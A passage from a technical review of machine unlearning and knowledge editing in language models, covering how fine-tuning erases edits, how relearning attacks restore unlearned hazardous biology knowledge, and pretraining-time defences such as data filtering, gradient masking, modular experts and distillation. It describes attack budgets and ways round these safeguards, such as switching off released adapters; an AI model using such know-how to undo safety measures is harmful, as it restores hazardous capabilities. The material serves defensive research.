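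$H(p_t)$ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's prediction for token $t$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy reaches its maximum, $\log V$, when every token is equally likely. The loss for a token becomes zero when its entropy reaches 70 percent of that maximum. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is the uncertainty of an even choice among about 3,800 tokens. The token then stops contributing to the training update, which prevents the runaway damage of gradient ascent.

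Toufikuzzaman and colleagues scored models on TOFU from 0 to 1, combining the model's usefulness, the probability it gave to forgotten answers, and the overlap between its answers and the true ones. BLADE scored between 0.80 and 0.81 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and two jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. But after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, BLADE's score fell by an average of 69 percent across two model sizes and three forget sets, compared with 61 percent for PDU, a strong rival. These figures come from one random seed.

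A fall of 69 percent would take a score of 0.81 to about 0.25. A model would get roughly that score if its usefulness were 0.6, it gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.8, and its own answers overlapped with them by 0.8. Such a model would be reproducing most of what it was supposed to have forgotten.

Some of this must be new learning, because the attacker trained the model on the answers themselves. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model that had never seen the answers before the attack, which would show how much is new. TOFU comes with a suitable model for this comparison.

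Toufikuzzaman and colleagues think that training stops as soon as the model has forgotten enough, which leaves no safety margin. The adapters are probably another reason the unlearning is easy to undo. They amount to about 0.2 percent of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the pretrained weights beneath them don't change. Switching off the adapters restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider an advantage because it makes mistakes easy to reverse. If a developer released the adapters as separate files, an attacker could also switch them off, without any training.

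They also tried the method without adapters, training all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model to forget the Harry Potter books. The model forgot even more thoroughly, but its score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell from 0.66 to 0.31. They did not test whether that version was harder to retrain.

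## Why edits and recent facts fade while pretrained knowledge lasts

Further training often restores knowledge that developers tried to unlearn, and tends to erase facts recently added to a model. Both effects would make sense if pretraining builds a slow component that later changes hardly affect. Knowledge editing, a direct change to weights meant to replace one stored fact with another, is a good way to test this idea because the editor knows which fact was added, when, and in which layers.

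### How an edit goes in

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the template for most later methods, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used causal tracing to choose a middle MLP layer and treated its second matrix $W$, which holds the value vectors, as a memory. In their terms, a key $k$ is the layer's whole list of coefficients at one position in the text, and a value $v$ is the layer's output there, so $Wk = v$.

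Suppose an editor wants the model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME starts by finding the key for the subject. It puts 50 short random openings in front of "Space Needle" and averages the coefficients at the last token of the name. Next, it searches for an output $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Paris" but would hardly change how it continues "Space Needle is a". Only then does it change the weights, by solving

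$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of everything else in the layer. The solution adds a single term to $W$:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily other content uses each coefficient. For example, a layer with two coefficients and one output number might have weights $W = (2, 1)$. The key $k_* = (1, 1)$ then gives 3, and the editor wants 8. If other facts use the first coefficient more, $C$ might have 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes the update $(1, 4)$. The new weights $(3, 5)$ give 8, and most of the change is in the second weight, which matters less to other facts.

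MEMIT, a 2023 method by Meng and others, inserts thousands of facts at once and spreads them over several layers. It replaces the strict condition with a compromise between new and old facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, write the solution as

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (K_0 K_0^\top + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - W K_1$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and values of the new facts and $K_0$ has the keys of facts to preserve, typically 100,000 from Wikipedia. In the small example the update is about $(0.56, 2.22)$, which raises the output only to 5.8.

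AlphaEdit avoids the compromise by allowing changes only in directions that the preserved facts don't use. It finds the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, keeps those with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and forms the projection $P = \hat U \hat U^\top$. Multiplying the update by $P$ removes everything outside those directions. If the eigenvalues were exactly zero, we would have

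$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0 = V_0$$

so the preserved facts would produce the same values as before. In the example, if the preserved facts used only the first coefficient, the update would be $(0, 5)$, leaving aside a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep updates small.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 in sequence. By their measure, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 percent of the new facts and MEMIT on 65.7 percent. AlphaEdit only partly protected neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same. The score on those facts fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and to 51.6 percent with MEMIT.

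All three methods rewrite value vectors, which common unlearning methods seem to leave mostly unchanged. If rewriting these vectors were enough to make a change last, edits should survive fine-tuning well.

### What fine-tuning does to edits

In *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 200 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. They edited models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then fine-tuned them on 170,000 unrelated commonsense questions. The edited facts came from two datasets, zsRE, where the model has to produce the new answer, and CounterFact, where the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one.

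The table gives some of their success rates for 1,000 edits. The "never edited" column shows how often the original model already met the standard.

| Model, method and dataset | Never edited | Edited | After low-rank adapters | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, AlphaEdit, zsRE | 45.6% | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |
| Llama2, AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 11.4% | 99.1% | 52.4% | 48.6% |
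| GPT2-XL, MEMIT, zsRE | 32.8% | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT, zsRE | 23.5% | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 15.0% | 98.4% | 99.7% | 98.0% |

Cheng and colleagues single out the fall in the top row, from 93.23 to 50.45 percent, as the largest. The never-edited model scored 46.9 percent after the same adapter training, so only about 3.5 points of the original 48-point gain from editing remained. On CounterFact, which uses an easier standard, nearly half of the gain survived.

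Full fine-tuning lowered Llama2's zsRE score to well below its level before any editing. The model's score on neighbouring facts also fell, from 34.3 to 15.4 percent, so much of the zsRE drop comes from general damage to the model rather than decay of the edits.

Some edits survived fine-tuning. GPT-J kept nearly all its CounterFact edits in most settings, and full fine-tuning hardly affected its 1,000 zsRE edits. In GPT2-XL, the success rate of MEMIT edits even rose after full fine-tuning, because some edits that had failed at first began to work. Cheng and colleagues noticed that edits which lasted or appeared late often had common words as their targets, such as "English" or "piano". A model may drift toward such words anyway, so a correct answer after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that an edit survived. Two other apparent successes, in GPT-J and Llama2, are doubtful. After 100 AlphaEdit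 edits on zsRE and training with DoRA, a variant of low-rank adapters, all three reported scores for both models match the scores before fine-tuning to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.

A success rate can hide losses if other edits start to work at the same time. Cheng and colleagues therefore define an edit flip ratio:

$$\mathrm{EFR} = \frac{\text{edits that worked before fine-tuning and failed after it}}{\text{all edits}}$$

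If 900 of 1,000 edits work and fine-tuning undoes 90 of them, the flip ratio is 9 percent, even if some of the 100 failed edits start to work. The measure is sensible, but the published values are hard to reconcile with the success rates. For 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, adapter training lowered the success rate from 99.1 to 94.3 percent, and the reported flip ratio is 22.4 percent. Only 0.9 percent of the edits had failed before and could have started to work. If both figures cover the same edits, the flip ratio can therefore be at most 5.7 percent, which is the 4.8-point drop plus that 0.9.

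### Which layers matter

Cheng and colleagues made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in layers 4 to 8 of Llama2 and then trained adapters. They report edit success rates of 90.6 percent after training all layers, 57.8 percent after training only the edited layers, and 60.3 percent after training only the others. Strangely, these figures imply that training only the unedited layers removes far more edits than training all of them.

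The odd result probably comes from a mix-up in the table. The table's Llama2 figures for the unedited model, the edited model and the model with all layers trained are identical to the GPT2-XL figures elsewhere in the paper. The paper also gives a figure of 56.9 percent for Llama2 with all layers trained. With that figure, training all layers removes the most edits and training only the non-edited layers removes the fewest. The same correction produces the same order for 100 edits, with rates of 61, 66 and 72 percent. A smaller version of the odd result remains in GPT-J, where the rate for 100 MEMIT edits fell from 99.1 to 89.9 percent with all layers trained and to 86.4 percent with only the non-edited layers trained.

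Even after the correction, training only the unedited layers destroys many edits. The algebra suggests that this happens because an edit works only if earlier layers still produce the key it was built for and later layers still use its output in the same way. AlphaEdit may be especially sensitive to changes in other layers because it relies on directions that other facts hardly use. Suppose the new fact's key has a component of only 0.1 in such a direction. To add 5 to the output, the edit needs a weight of 50 there. If training elsewhere shifts the component from 0.1 to 0.05, the edit loses half its effect, although its own weights haven't changed.

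Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that location had a stronger effect in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They edited layer 10 and then fine-tuned a window of five layers at a time. The edit faded most when the window was centred on layer 10 and lasted better when the window was farther away. In a related test, they edited layer 1 and fine-tuned only the layers after layer 40, and the edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. The window's position made little difference to pretrained facts, perhaps because the model stores each of them across many layers.

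### Edited facts and pretrained facts side by side

Fine-tuning might erase edits and pretrained knowledge equally, so testing whether pretrained knowledge is more durable requires measuring both. Wen and Zhang compared them using 50 facts to edit and 100 others that the model already knew. They removed from the fine-tuning data any text that shared content words with the prompts, so that the data could not contradict the edits or reinforce the old facts. They counted a fact as retained if the right answer was the model's first choice, ignoring function words such as "the".

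They got these results after teaching Llama3-8B to follow instructions:

| Editing method | Edited facts retained | Pretrained facts retained |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning gradients into edits. After later fine-tuning, the model scored almost the same on edited facts as on pretrained ones, but the two scores had started at different levels. The model got every edited fact right just after editing, while editing had already lowered its score on pretrained facts from 100 to about 80 percent. Fine-tuning then lowered the score on edited facts by about 18 points and barely changed the score on pretrained facts.

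The model's confidence doesn't explain the gap. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the probability of the new answers above 99 percent, but the pretrained answers lasted better with a probability of only around 60 percent. A high probability shows that a fact strongly affects the output now, but is weak evidence of how well the fact will survive further training.

The comparison favours pretrained knowledge in one respect, because Wen and Zhang kept only facts for which the original model's probability for the right answer was at least 10 percentage points higher than for any other answer. Facts that appeared only a few times in the pretraining data might fade much faster.

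### Whether the old answer comes back

In most cases that researchers have examined, fine-tuning an edited model doesn't bring back the original answer. If fine-tuning simply removed the edit, that answer should reappear, as unlearned knowledge does in the relearning tests.

Before editing, GPT-2 XL completed "Windows Mobile 6.5 was developed by" with "Microsoft" with 26 percent probability. Editing the model with ROME changed the answer to "Apple", with 99 percent probability. Wen and Zhang then fine-tuned the model on general web text. The probability of "Apple" fell to 30 percent within the first half of the first pass, and "Apple" was out of the top three by the middle of the second. At the end of the second pass, the leading answers were "Intel", "Nokia" and "Google", not "Microsoft". Across their 50 edits, the model usually ended up with a related word like these, and the original answer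 stayed improbable.

Cheng and colleagues give three examples of erased edits. In the first, an edit had changed a television show's country from India to Poland, and the model went back to answering India. In the second, an edit had changed an engraver's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but the model later answered London. The model also gave a new wrong answer to the third question, about the classification of a lichen family. Three hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, but they are consistent with Wen and Zhang's view that losing an edit and recovering the old fact are different events. CounterFact's standard doesn't separate the two, because an edit fails whenever the old answer becomes more probable than the new one, even if the model would give neither.

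This complicates the idea that later changes are a fast layer on top of intact slow weights. In the simplest version of that idea, "Apple" fades because training shrinks the change the edit made, so "Microsoft" should return. Instead, training seems to have stopped the edit from working without undoing it. The answer still includes "a technology company", which suggests that the model kept the general category and lost the particular name, though nobody has traced this inside the network.

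Unlearned facts may come back more readily because unlearning moves the weights in a direction that many facts share. These experiments used ROME to make one edit at a time, so there was no shared shift to reverse, and the fine-tuning data was deliberately unrelated to the edits. A fairer comparison, which neither study tried, would edit several hundred facts at once, retrain the model on the original versions of some of them, and check whether the other originals return.

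### Recent facts that unlearning can remove

Deeb and Roger tested the reverse case, in which the recent fact is the one to remove. They fine-tuned a model on invented birth years and then tried to unlearn them. After unlearning by gradient difference or training on false answers, retraining on four-fifths of the birth years gave a recovery rate below 35 percent on the remaining fifth, compared with at least 88 percent for facts from pretraining. With RMU, the recovery rate stayed high even for the birth years.

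If the original model got nearly every year right after retraining, a rate of 35 percent corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 35 percent, not far above the 31.2 percent that the never-trained baseline reached. So two of the three methods may have left little to recover. This is some of the best evidence that unlearning can remove a fact from a language model and not just suppress it, but it applies only to facts that the model had learned late.

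RMU is probably an exception because it scrambles activations on the relevant text without targeting the answer, which can leave even a shallow memory in place. Gradient difference and training on false answers both change the probability of the year, so they directly counter what the model has just learned in fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. But they tried only one dataset of this kind, and the result is fragile. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names mistakenly appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining did recover the information. Replacing the duplicates changed the result for the two methods. It is not clear why a few repeated names matter so much.

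### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a quantitative reason why early training might outlast late training. They start from the equivalence between prediction and compression: a model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. They then ask what happens to a model's compression of a large dataset $D_1$, such as the pretraining text, and a small one $D_2$, such as the data used to align it, when a little new data disturbs the model. Up to a constant factor, their theorem gives

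$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is the change in how well the model compresses it. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer one stretches less. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment 10 million, the disturbance should affect the aligned behaviour about 100,000 times as much. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretrained behaviour elasticity.

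Their experiments concern behaviour rather than facts. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The behaviour from the first round of training declined quickly, then levelled off. The initial decline was faster in larger models, among sizes of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens.

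Ji and colleagues also found that models trained on more positive examples lost the behaviour faster and ended up worse. This fits the spring picture less well. More data should make the spring stiffer, so those models should change less. Ji and colleagues attribute the rapid fall to the models' greater distance from their pretrained state, but distance doesn't appear in the formula.

The theorem also assumes a model trained on all the data together, which makes the order of training irrelevant. Real fine-tuning comes last and can overwrite what the model learned earlier, as the old experiments on catastrophic interference showed. Ji and colleagues don't apply the formula to single facts. If it held for them, a fact that appears in 10,000 documents should be about 1,000 times as resistant as one that appears in ten, and an edit, which rests on a single statement, should be among the least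 stable things in the model. This prediction agrees with the retention results. But GPT-2 XL did not go back to outputting "Microsoft", as it would have if it had returned to its pretrained behaviour.

### Age, repetition or dependence

Some patients with amnesia lose recent memories but keep older ones, which suggests that human memories become safer with age as the brain consolidates them. Age alone can't protect a language model's knowledge, because its weights don't change between training runs. Pretraining text is also shuffled, so a model may have last seen a "pretrained" fact near the end of the run. Wen and Zhang's results also count against age as the explanation, since ROME and MALMEN edits were equally recent when fine-tuning began, but MALMEN's lasted more than twice as well.

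Repetition in many forms is a better candidate explanation. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts are robust because they appeared in many different sentences during training, whereas an edit usually enforces one pattern in a few layers. They don't test this, but one of their findings is consistent with it. In GPT-2 XL, edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived worst under most kinds of fine-tuning, but ROME's survived best of all when the fine-tuning data consisted of short factual statements in the same format as the edits. An edit's survival therefore seems to depend on the format used to make it. MALMEN's edits may last because methods of its type train on rephrased versions of a fact, but the difference could also be due to location, since MALMEN edits the last six layers of the model and ROME edits layer 6.

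Knowledge might also last because much else depends on the same weights. Weights that serve thousands of facts affect the loss on almost any text, so ordinary training tends to correct them when they drift, while a weight that serves only one fact gets hardly any correction. Editing methods put new facts in little-used directions. ROME steers its update away from heavily used directions, and AlphaEdit forbids them altogether. This protects old knowledge from the edit, but it may also mean that the training that maintains old knowledge doesn't maintain the edit.

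If so, AlphaEdit's edits should decay more than MEMIT's, and Cheng and colleagues report that they do. The evidence is clearest in Llama2, where 1,000 CounterFact edits lost 47 points after adapter training when made with AlphaEdit and 6 when made with MEMIT. In GPT2-XL, however, AlphaEdit's edits lost less than MEMIT's (11 points against 15). The dependence explanation therefore has little direct support. Repetition fits the results so far more easily, but the two are hard to separate in real text because a fact that many documents mention is usually one that many other facts depend on.

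An experiment with invented facts could separate the effects of varied wording, related facts and training order. A trainer could mix facts about imaginary towns into continued pretraining, mentioning each town equally often. Some towns would appear in one fixed sentence and others in many different ones. Within each group, half the towns would have no related facts, and half would have residents, roads and events that make sense only if the basic fact is true. The trainer would also introduce some towns early in the run and others late. The trainer would then fine-tune the model on unrelated text, record which facts survive, and run an unlearning and relearning test on the rest.

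## Keeping hazardous knowledge out or in parts that can be cut away

If pretraining makes facts durable by repeating them in many forms, the surest way to keep a fact out of a model is never to train on it. A developer who has already trained the model, or who wants some users to have the knowledge, may instead be able to store the knowledge in removable parts, train a freshly initialized model to imitate an unlearned one, or move the knowledge into new parts after pretraining.

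### Leaving the data out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first searches every document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. More than 90 percent of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small classifier then scores the rest, and the filter drops those that score above a threshold. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

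O'Brien and colleagues filtered most of the training data with the first stage alone. For the first 500 billion tokens, they dropped every document with two or more listed terms, 8.4 percent of the total. They used the classifier for only one version of the model, and only in the last 50 billion tokens, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4 to 5.0 percent. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, and found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology.

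They also found a flaw in WMDP biology, the usual benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so a model can do much better than guessing without knowing any biology. They therefore kept only the questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In a second test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options. On that test, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

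O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the biology forget set for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. The difference makes sense if the filtered models had no dormant knowledge for unrelated training to revive.

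These models are close to the never-trained baseline that Deeb and Roger lacked for facts from pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues have released them, so other researchers can remove the hazardous knowledge from the unfiltered model by unlearning, then attack it alongside a filtered one.

Even so, a 10,000-step attack is small. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and its text amounted to less than 0.06 percent of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues think that an attacker would have more trouble collecting good text than paying for the computation, and they cite the high cost of making WMDP. But that cost included writing and checking questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

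*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found a much smaller advantage for filtering over unlearning in one comparison. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and measured how much medical text an attacker must train a model on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text as a model unlearned with RMU.

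Removing single tokens worked better, and restoring the medical knowledge then took 13 times as much text as after RMU. A classifier marks medical words and phrases wherever they occur, such as a mention of hepatitis B in an article about genetically modified sweet potatoes, and a placeholder replaces them. Before any attack, the resulting model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation, compared with about one 30th for document filtering. Models evidently learn a good deal of medicine from passing mentions in unrelated documents.

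With every filter Rathi and Radford used, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to catch up through fine-tuning. This share fell even faster for RMU, so filtering's relative advantage over RMU grew with model size.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with active suppression by mixing gradient ascent steps into pretraining on filtered text. At 1 billion parameters, the resulting model needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone to reach the unfiltered model's loss. The model trained with filtering alone had never seen medicine and still learned it from far less text, so DETER's training must have made medicine harder to learn. An attacker could get around this by fine-tuning a different open model.

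### Storing hazardous knowledge apart from the start

Filters make many mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hazardous-biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 percent of the relevant documents, but only 44 percent of what it flags is relevant. A looser filter would keep more useful text but also let more hazardous text through.

Their alternative, selective gradient masking (SGTM), trains on the hazardous text but confines most of what the model learns from it to a small set of weights. It is a version of gradient routing, a 2024 technique that controls which weights each text can change. Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every block as "forget" weights and calls the rest "retain" weights. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, and each group has its own rule:

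| Text | When the model predicts | When the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | All weights take part | Only forget weights change |
| Labelled harmless | Forget weights count as zero | Only retain weights change |
| Unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights change |

After training, the developer permanently sets the forget weights to zero. The second rule prepares the model for this by training it to work without them.

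Suppose a retain weight is 0.50, a forget weight is 0.10, and training on a text about viruses would normally raise both by 0.02. If the text is labeled hazardous, only the forget weight changes, to 0.12. If it has no label, the weights become 0.52 and 0.12, and the change to the retain weight remains after the forget weight is deleted.

In practice, the retain weights learn less from unlabelled hazardous text than this example suggests. Once the forget weights have specialized in a subject, most of the learning from unlabelled text about it also happens in them, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the forget weights were deleted, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model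 trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is easy to separate from English, because many of its words appear nowhere else in the training text.

Biology is harder to separate, and Shilov and colleagues tested it on a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP units in each block. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another that also lacked the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered one:

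| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million tokens |
| SGTM | 92 million tokens |

Biology made up 3.7 percent of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The SGTM model therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training contained, which is close to learning the subject from scratch, while the RMU model needed about a tenth as much.

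The gap between 85 and 92 million is only 25 steps of fine-tuning, and part of it may exist because SGTM left the model slightly worse at everything, equivalent to losing 5 or 6 percent of its training computation. Shilov and colleagues trained a model without biology articles and stopped early, so that it was equally weak. In the later stages of relearning, the two models progressed at about the same pace. SGTM's clearer advantage is that its model retained more knowledge of related subjects than the strictly filtered one, while knowing less biology than either filtered model.

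### A switch for each subject

A virology laboratory might need a model that knows about viruses but not about hacking. With filtering, every such combination requires its own pretraining run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get them all from one run with a method called GRAM, which places a small extra MLP for each sensitive subject beside the main one in every block. The output is

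$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the main MLP, the other $E_i$ are the extra modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is on and 0 if it is off.

In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be switched on or off, which gives 16 combinations. Training on virology text always changed the virology module but changed the main weights only half the time. During training on ordinary text, a random module was on in one batch out of five, so the model learned to work with or without it. If sensitive text changes the main weights more often, the model is better at the subject when the module is on, but more of that knowledge also remains when the module is off.

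Roland and colleagues measure the ability that remains on a subject as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary training run that would give the same loss on that subject. When only half of the text had labels, the ratio was 0.60 for switched-off subjects and 0.85 for filtering. Absorption probably explains this advantage too. But 0.60 is still high, because the model predicted the forbidden text as well as an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through training. Much of that ability may be general skill with language, which the loss doesn't separate from knowledge of viruses.

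With complete labels, GRAM performed nearly as well as filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. So did a simpler method that trained one low-rank adapter per subject on top of a model that had not been trained on any of the subjects, but the adapters interfered with each other when several were active at once.

Larger models seemed to resist relearning better, but the attack always used about half a million tokens, which is a smaller fraction of a larger model's training data. Rathi and Radford's test better shows how much training an attacker would need, because it continues until the model has caught up. Anthropic, where some of GRAM's inventors work, also says that nobody has tried the method at the scale of its leading models or in a production training pipeline.

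### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

All these methods must begin during pretraining. For a model that already has the knowledge, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) proposes unlearning that knowledge and then training a new model to imitate the first model's outputs, which is called distillation.

The idea came from an experiment that separates a model's behaviour from its weights. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the same outputs. When they fine-tuned all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two.

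This confirms that a model can behave almost exactly like one that never had the knowledge and still have it in its weights.

The new model relearned slowly because it learned only from the other model's outputs, which contained hardly any Korean. When Lee and colleagues distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, the copies also relearned far more slowly than the originals, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

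Distilling into random weights can cost about as much as pretraining again. A cheaper version, UNDO, only partly erases the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to erase. At $\alpha = 0.6$, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a little noise. With more damage, the repair takes more computation and the result is harder to reverse. In small models, the strongest setting matched the resistance of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

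The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to unlearn the WMDP subjects in Gemma-2-2B, shrinking every weight by a quarter and adding no noise. The model relearned the subjects more slowly, but its MMLU score was nearly 5 percent lower, and some other methods balanced the two about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original pretraining.

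Shrinking the weights may itself be useful, because in Stone and Jupp's linear networks, relearning some items after this kind of forgetting tends to make the others worse. It is unknown whether this also happens in transformers.

Companies often already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so applying unlearning to the large model first would add little to their costs.

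### Moving knowledge into new experts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move hazardous knowledge within a finished model and then cut it out. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which have many small MLPs, called experts, in each block instead of one large MLP. A router scores the experts for every token and uses only those with the highest scores. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they tested, has 256 such experts in each of its 40 layers and uses 8 of them per token, plus one that is always on.

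REX first counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on general text, then ranks the experts in each layer by how much higher the hazardous percentage is. An expert that handles 12 percent of hazardous tokens and 2 percent of general ones ranks above one that handles 30 and 25 percent, although the model uses the second one more. REX copies the top eight experts in each layer, adds the copies as new experts, and weakens the originals. For biology in Qwen3.5, it multiplies the originals by 0.5.

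Training then continues on both kinds of text under masking rules similar to SGTM's. Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text can change only the original ones. The router learns from both, but it cannot send general text to the new experts. The method deliberately relies on catastrophic forgetting, since the original experts' hazardous knowledge should fade once hazardous text no longer changes them.

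Two additional losses train the router to keep the subjects apart. If $\bar z$ is the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts, the first loss for biology in Qwen3.5 is

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} 6\,\max(0,\ 0.75 - \bar z) & \text{on hazardous text} \\ \max(0,\ \bar z - 0.02) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

If the new experts get 60 percent of the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is $6 \times 0.15 = 0.9$, and it disappears once they get 75 percent. The second loss applies to general text and pushes the new experts' scores below the level at which the router would choose them.

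Finally, Jin and colleagues delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining ones. In four of their six experiments, including the one on biology in Qwen3.5, they set the new experts' learning rate to zero during relocation. Those experts therefore learned nothing from the hazardous text, and the researchers "moved" the knowledge by copying experts, weakening the originals and redirecting the router.

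### What stays in the remaining weights

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, leaving out life-science material. The WMDP biology score for RMU, the best rival method on Qwen3.5 before this step, rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. The score for REX rose only from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, still below what a model would score by always choosing the longest answer.

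However, the REX model had its new experts back in place during fine-tuning, and Jin and colleagues deleted them again afterwards. Their other tests on Qwen3.5 show how much this matters:

| Version of the model | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same, then fine-tuned without the new experts | 63.0% | 79.4% |
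| The same, but fine-tuned with the new experts and deleted again | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 82.0% |

Deleting the new experts removed only about a third of the accuracy above guessing. RMU removed most of the rest, but fine-tuning without the new experts brought the score back to 63.0 percent, almost exactly its level before RMU. The same happened in Intern-S2, with scores of 64.3 and 64.6 percent. It looks as if the deletion lasted while RMU only suppressed what was left. Gemma 4 fits this less well, since its score was 70.2 percent before RMU and 55.7 percent after fine-tuning. On cybersecurity, all three models recovered only part of what RMU had suppressed.

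The 42.8 percent figure therefore applies to a developer who finishes fine-tuning before releasing the model. Someone who downloads it doesn't have the new experts and can't protect the remaining weights this way. For that person, 63.0 percent is a better guide, though Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the released version a second time. They also did not report an attack with hazardous biology text, which would probably recover more. Still, 63.0 percent is well below the 78.8 percent the model reached when they used the same RMU treatment without deleting anything.

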